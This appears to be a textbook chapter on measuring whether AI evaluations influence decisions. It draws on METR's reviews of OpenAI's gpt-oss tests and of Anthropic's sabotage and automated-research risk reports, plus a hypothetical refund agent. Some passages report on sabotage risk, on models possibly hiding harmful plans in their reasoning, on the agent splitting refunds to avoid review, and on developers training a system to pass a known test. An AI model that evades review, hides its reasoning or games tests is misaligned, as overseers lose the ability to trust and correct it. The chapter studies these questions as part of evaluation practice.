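Evaluators' methods need supporting evidence too, and few have any. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, designed a framework at Carnegie Mellon University and then tried it out. It consists of a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life, interview questions for each group, a rubric for rating the development process and its results, and a template for the final report.

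The researchers applied the framework to two working systems, a tool that labels business documents at a large company and a tool that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They found problems specific to each system. They also interviewed six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance, whose comments gave some support for the framework's soundness and usability. The trials also showed that assurance teams need flexibility in how they apply the framework, and that the timing of the work matters.

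Kim and colleagues define an effective framework as one that causes its intended results, such as the discovery of faults. Their trials couldn't show that the framework did this, because its designers ran the trials and nobody examined the same systems without it. A good auditor might have found the same problems without the framework. They describe their evidence as early and call for larger and longer studies. In such a study, researchers could plant faults in a few systems, have some outside teams use the framework and others use their normal methods, and compare how many of the faults each group finds.

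## Checking whether an evaluation changed anything

A sound evaluation of the refund agent does customers little good if the shop would have acted the same way without the evaluation. Checking whether an evaluation had any influence means comparing what happened with what would have happened without it, as evaluators do when they study an AI system's effects.

### What counts as influence

Researchers who studied social programmes took up this question in the 1970s, when governments were paying for many evaluations and seemed to ignore most of them. The American sociologist Carol Weiss thought critics of this neglect were looking for too narrow an effect. In *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979), she argued that a single study seldom settles a decision. Its ideas may spread slowly among officials and change what they regard as a problem, or officials may cite it to support what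 they had already decided. Michael Quinn Patton, who wrote the handbook *Utilization-Focused Evaluation*, later added "process use", the changes that come from taking part in an evaluation rather than from reading its findings.

| Kind of influence | At the shop | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| A changed decision | The shop meant to end evening reviews but keeps them because of the report | A dated plan to end the reviews, and minutes that give the report as the reason for keeping them |
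| A changed understanding | Managers come to see split refunds as a way of avoiding review, where they used to see a harmless shortcut | Their written answers to the same questions before and after reading the report |
| A change caused by taking part | While collecting logs for the evaluator, the supplier notices that its software has not been saving refusals | A repair that predates the findings, in an area the evaluator had asked about |
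| Mere justification | The shop signs the contract in May and quotes the June report in its publicity | A decision that predates the findings, and a manager who can't name a result that would have changed it |

A board can honestly use an evaluation to justify a decision it has already made. The decision may have been good, and the board may need to explain it to other people. But the evaluation didn't cause the decision, so the decision shouldn't be counted as one of its effects.

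Changes in people's understanding are the hardest of these to establish afterwards, because people misremember what they used to think. The evaluator has to ask them what they think before they see the findings.

### Keeping a log

Patton advises evaluators to identify at the start who will use the findings and for what. The shop might write down that the head of customer service will decide on 1 April whether to end evening reviews, currently intends to end them, and would keep them if the agent exceeded its limit even once. If the head of customer service can't think of any result that would change that plan, the evaluation can't affect the decision, and the evaluator should look for another decision that is still open.

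The evaluator should also ask the supplier for a dated list of its planned improvements, and get it before sharing any findings. Later answers are less reliable because a proud supplier may say it was going to make every change anyway, while one that wants a good relationship with the evaluator may give the evaluation too much credit.

Each recommendation then gets its own entry in a log, worded specifically enough for two people to agree on whether the supplier has carried it out. The entry records the supplier's response, its reasons and the date, and should list a promise separately from a finished change. Finally, the evaluator looks for evidence that doesn't depend on either side's account of its own importance, such as software change records, budgets, minutes and successive drafts of a policy.

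Suppose the evaluator delivers 20 recommendations on 3 March. These are five of the entries.

| Recommendation | Response | Already planned? | Independent trace | Credit to the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add up refunds by order and block totals above $100 | Done on 14 March | No | The software change record cites the report | Probably all of it |
| Save the agent's reasons for refusing a claim | Done on 20 March | Yes, for April | The supplier's February plan | At most a few weeks' gain in time |
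| Translate the appeals page | Done on 2 April | No | A regulator's letter of 25 February asks for the same thing | Shared, or none |
| Test payments by voucher | Promised for June | No | None yet | None yet |
| Hire an evening reviewer who speaks Spanish | Rejected on 25 March because of the cost | No | Minutes of a budget meeting | None |

By the end of the year, the supplier and the shop have adopted 12 of the 20 recommendations, or 60 percent. Five of the 12 were in the February plan, so the evaluation could have caused at most 7 of the changes, or 35 percent of the recommendations. The true number may be lower, since the regulator's letter alone might have got the appeals page translated, and the supplier might have found some of the faults by itself.

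The 35 percent figure also gives every recommendation equal weight, though blocking split refunds could matter more than the other six changes together. An evaluator could raise the adoption rate by recommending easy changes, so evaluators should log each problem's severity before anyone knows the response.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss tests

A real log of this kind exists for gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI released in 2025 with open weights, which anyone can download and train further. Before the release, OpenAI trained versions of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to test whether a malicious user could get the model to the "High" level of ability defined in its safety policy. METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, 6 of them urgent.

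| Subject | Urgent recommendations implemented | All recommendations implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the model's best performance | 4 of 4 | 5 of 7 |
| Additional tests | 1 of 1 | 2 of 6 |
| Safeguards | None made | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Total | 5 of 6 | 8 of 17 |

OpenAI counted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted. METR counted 8, made up of 5 of the 6 urgent recommendations (83 percent) and 3 of the other 11 (27 percent). The difference may be due to an urgent request that METR rated as partially addressed. OpenAI may have put the most important work first. But it had restricted METR to recommendations that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days, which would tend to raise the adoption rate.

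Some of the changes were substantial. An earlier OpenAI model had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, which made the fourth, ProtocolQA, especially important. ProtocolQA measures whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. METR asked for further checks on this test. An earlier version had overestimated performance, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected one. OpenAI also followed METR's advice to train the model on material more like ProtocolQA, using biology protocols with deliberate errors.

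OpenAI said less about what would count as "High". When METR raised the matter again, the company replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not disclose them or explain how it had chosen them.

In its model card, OpenAI lists the recommendations it implemented separately from those it did not adopt. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) adds that assessors' feedback changed the final training process. This is good evidence of influence because the company publicly committed to specific changes. Not all of it is evidence of METR's influence, though, because other outside reviewers also made recommendations.

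Comparing OpenAI's early draft with its published paper would help show what the reviewers changed. METR's account originally mentioned differences between the two when discussing the thresholds. OpenAI treats drafts as confidential, so it had METR remove the reference. Rules about publication can therefore prevent readers from learning what an evaluation changed, as well as what it found.

OpenAI says that outside assessments have shaped its deployment decisions, but for gpt-oss it documents only a change to the tests. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. Whoever keeps the log can credit METR with improving the evidence for that decision, but not with changing the decision.

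### METR's early reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025, which makes it possible to trace its influence on the company over several rounds. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 might act against people's intentions in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Some of those 12 were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 were no longer listed.

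An issue that an evaluator raises can disappear because the developer fixed it or because the evaluator backed down. METR says that Anthropic's published report addressed many of the issues METR had raised. For example, METR recommended summarising some redacted information about how Anthropic's models differed in ability. In response, the final report disclosed that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective computing power used to train Opus 4.

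Taking part also affected Anthropic. The company wrote in its pilot report that METR's questions had exposed an internal miscommunication about whether training might discourage a model from revealing harmful plans in its written reasoning. It said the work with METR had helped speed up some changes in its practices. If those changes were already under way, METR should get credit only for the time saved.

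Something similar happened in August 2026, when Anthropic found its fourth hacking incident while gathering transcripts for METR. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in the wider search that followed, a simple filter flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. METR had recommended none of this. A log of recommendations alone would miss it, so the log also needs a place for changes that nobody recommended.

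### The February 2026 risk report

In its next general risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little danger of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

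METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found serious faults in this survey. The lowest answer staff could give was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50 percent, so someone who put the chance at 1 percent would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 45 percent. The survey's title and wording also suggested that its purpose was to rule the danger out.

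Five of the 16 initially gave some other answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on these employees, but it had received only summaries of the conversations. People may also be more willing to play down a risk in a conversation than in a survey.

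METR also objected that AI could greatly accelerate research without automating all of it, for example if people chose the direction and AI did everything else. It concluded that the report's evidence was inadequate but agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field.

The dates of the exchange help show what METR could have influenced. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April, and two finished reviews on 27 April. It based the original review on the report as it stood, and the updated one on the assumption that Anthropic would admit that one participant had not answered and describe the software improvements as "modest". Those corrections resolved one significant issue and one minor issue, but METR still judged the evidence inadequate.

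These were small revisions that METR expected but Anthropic had not yet published. In a log, both would count as promised until the corrected report appeared. METR advised readers to rely on the original review.

Publishing both versions is a good way to show an evaluation's influence, because readers can see that METR removed two issues in response to two specific corrections. METR had done something similar in March, when it published separate reviews of two versions of a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026).

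None of this could have changed the decision to release Opus 4.6, because customers were already using it. METR's main recommendations were for later surveys and reports. It wanted more participants, neutral wording and an answer option such as "below 1 percent", and it suggested tracking other signs of acceleration, including how efficiently Anthropic turned computing power into better models.

Anthropic may have acted on this advice. Its August risk report lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the policy changes since the previous report, and by the autumn the company was giving METR extensive internal data on acceleration. But Anthropic's models were improving quickly, so it had its own reasons to study acceleration. We would need to know what the company was planning before 25 March to credit METR with these changes.

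### The October and November reviews

METR reviewed two parts of the August report under very different terms.

| | October review | November review |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Misaligned behaviour when the stakes are high | Risks from automated AI research |
| Evidence | Anthropic's internal report and nothing else | A private version of the report and extensive other data |
| Anthropic's control | It could veto the review or redact any part of it | It could redact non-public information |
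| Redactions | None | Most of the evidence METR found most informative in the accompanying assessment |
| Verdict | The risk was low, though METR questioned the method | The risk from the models of 15 July was low, but they had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold |

The October review describes itself as relatively lightweight. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that after Anthropic read the draft, they clarified some wording and improved a point of method but changed none of their conclusions. The developer can therefore influence the evaluator too, and a log should record influence in both directions. The table's summary of the verdict follows Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

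With more access, METR was able to challenge Anthropic on a specific threshold. The difference between the reviews can't all be attributed to access, because the reviews covered different subjects and the case for acceleration may have been stronger. Greater access also gave Anthropic more to redact. The October review had no redactions because METR had seen little beyond the report.

So far, the November work has most clearly changed what people believe. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that many readers had come to expect faster progress. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.) He changed his own forecast only slightly, having already revised it substantially. METR's staff had not expected substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to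 1.3 this year.

Comparing a person's forecast from before they read the report with their forecast afterward can help show whether the report changed their mind. A collection of public reactions will exaggerate the effect, because people who change their minds are more likely to say so publicly than people who don't.

A change in belief may still lead to a decision. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full report and endorses a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. If Congress issued the subpoena and cited METR's findings, that would be strong evidence that the findings had influenced Congress. Anthropic could also say whether it accepts that its models had crossed the threshold, and what it has done as a result.

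### Influence that does harm

A developer can respond to an evaluation by training its system to pass the test. Suppose an evaluator gives the supplier the 60 large claims from its test, in which the agent split 4 refunds. The supplier trains the agent on those claims, and it splits none on a retest. The evaluator then writes 60 new claims, and the agent splits 4 refunds again. The evaluation has improved the agent's score on the original test without changing its behaviour. It may even have done harm, because the shop could end its evening reviews after seeing the perfect retest. Evaluators should therefore log a fault as repaired only when the system also improves on cases the developer has not seen.

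An evaluation can also reassure people more than its evidence justifies. A reader who knew only that METR reviewed the gpt-oss tests might assume that METR had approved the release. Someone who read only that METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was low would miss its view that the company's evidence was inadequate. METR states such limits prominently, usually near the top of a review, but people who summarise the review may leave them out. An evaluator can check by asking a sample of people who cite a report what they think it established. If most of them name something the evaluation never tested, the evaluator should publish a correction.

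Evaluators may also soften findings to keep their access. In the pilot review and the reviews of May, October and November 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low. An honest evaluator would agree if the risk was low, and so would one afraid of losing access. But METR also called the February evidence inadequate while Anthropic had the power to veto its review, which is hard to explain if METR was mainly trying to please the company. It could still have softened smaller points. The best protection is to keep every draft the developer has seen and record a reason for each later change, so that someone else can inspect them.

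### Evaluation in place of regulation

Voluntary evaluation would do the most far-reaching harm if it persuaded governments that they didn't need to regulate. Gyges, who doubted METR's independence and authority, argued that presenting METR as a meaningful check on Anthropic looked like an attempt to evade oversight and to sabotage oversight in general.

The White House accord is some evidence for this concern. Its voluntary commitments included a pledge to work with outside evaluators, and the vice president presented the accord as an alternative to regulation. But this doesn't show that Congress would have passed a law without the accord.

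Defenders of voluntary work reply that it develops methods which the law can later require. Legislators would find it hard to write useful rules for work that nobody had tried. METR wants regular outside assessment to become normal across the industry, though it did not design its first review of four companies to provide robust accountability.

METR's reviews support part of this reply. In May, METR said it wanted developers to give up their power to veto reviews and keep only a right to redact. By November, Anthropic had agreed to those terms. METR had also tried out a scale for grading how serious issues are and a format for showing what changed between drafts, both of which a regulator could adopt. The gpt-oss review exposed a gap that a law could fill by requiring developers to disclose the thresholds at which they consider a model dangerous.

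There is less evidence that evaluation methods have influenced law. METR lists written testimony that its president gave to the US Senate on 30 September about incidents involving AI agents, so its work has at least reached legislators. Showing that this work influenced a law would require finding METR's methods in a bill, along with drafts or statements explaining where they came from. Voluntary evaluation may or may not have influenced the Illinois audit requirement.

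A company's support for evaluators is also a poor predictor of which laws it will support. A draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress was leaked in October. Mowshowitz judged it stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He objected that it would have overridden significant parts of state law. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better.

Voluntary work also leaves out the hardest part of what a law has to do, which is to deal with companies that refuse a review. METR has learned how to review companies that agree to one. The reply is right about methods, but it doesn't justify waiting, because legislators could require access now while evaluators continue to improve the methods.

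### Why sound evaluations can fail and weak ones succeed

Anthropic based its judgement of Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which was weak evidence. METR's criticism was much more careful, but METR reported expecting only two revisions, both corrections to the text. The survey was available when Anthropic needed an answer, and its result allowed the company to carry on as planned. METR's review came after the release, and the work it recommended would take time. METR also agreed that the survey's conclusion was right, so an evaluation can influence a decision and reach the correct conclusion even when its evidence is weak.

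The same thing could easily happen at the shop. On the morning of the board's meeting, a supplier shows the board five successful conversations, and the board signs a two-year contract. A month later, an evaluator proves that the agent splits refunds, but the contract has no exit clause. The evaluator could have avoided this by finding out the date of the meeting and delivering a rough result before it.

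A sound evaluation can also change nothing because the reader has no authority to act, the report doesn't specify which decision it bears on, or redactions removed the evidence that would have persuaded someone. Weak evaluations often have the advantage of a single number that is easy to repeat.

A sound evaluation may be worth doing even when it changes nothing because it confirms that the existing plan was right. Suppose the shop's manager thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the agent splits refunds, which would cost $50,000 a year in fraud. Evening reviews would prevent the fraud but cost $20,000 a year. Without a test, the manager ends the reviews, because the expected loss from fraud is 0.2 × $50,000 = $10,000 a year.

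A perfect test would lead the manager to keep the reviews if the agent does split refunds, which would save $50,000 − $20,000 = $30,000. The expected value of the test is therefore

0.2 × $30,000 = $6,000 a year

Four times out of five, the result would be clean and the manager would end the reviews as planned. The log would then contain no changed decision, even though the test was worth up to $6,000. If the manager would have ended the reviews whatever the result, the test would have been worth nothing for this decision. Someone reading the log can tell these cases apart only if the manager wrote down in advance which result would change the plan.
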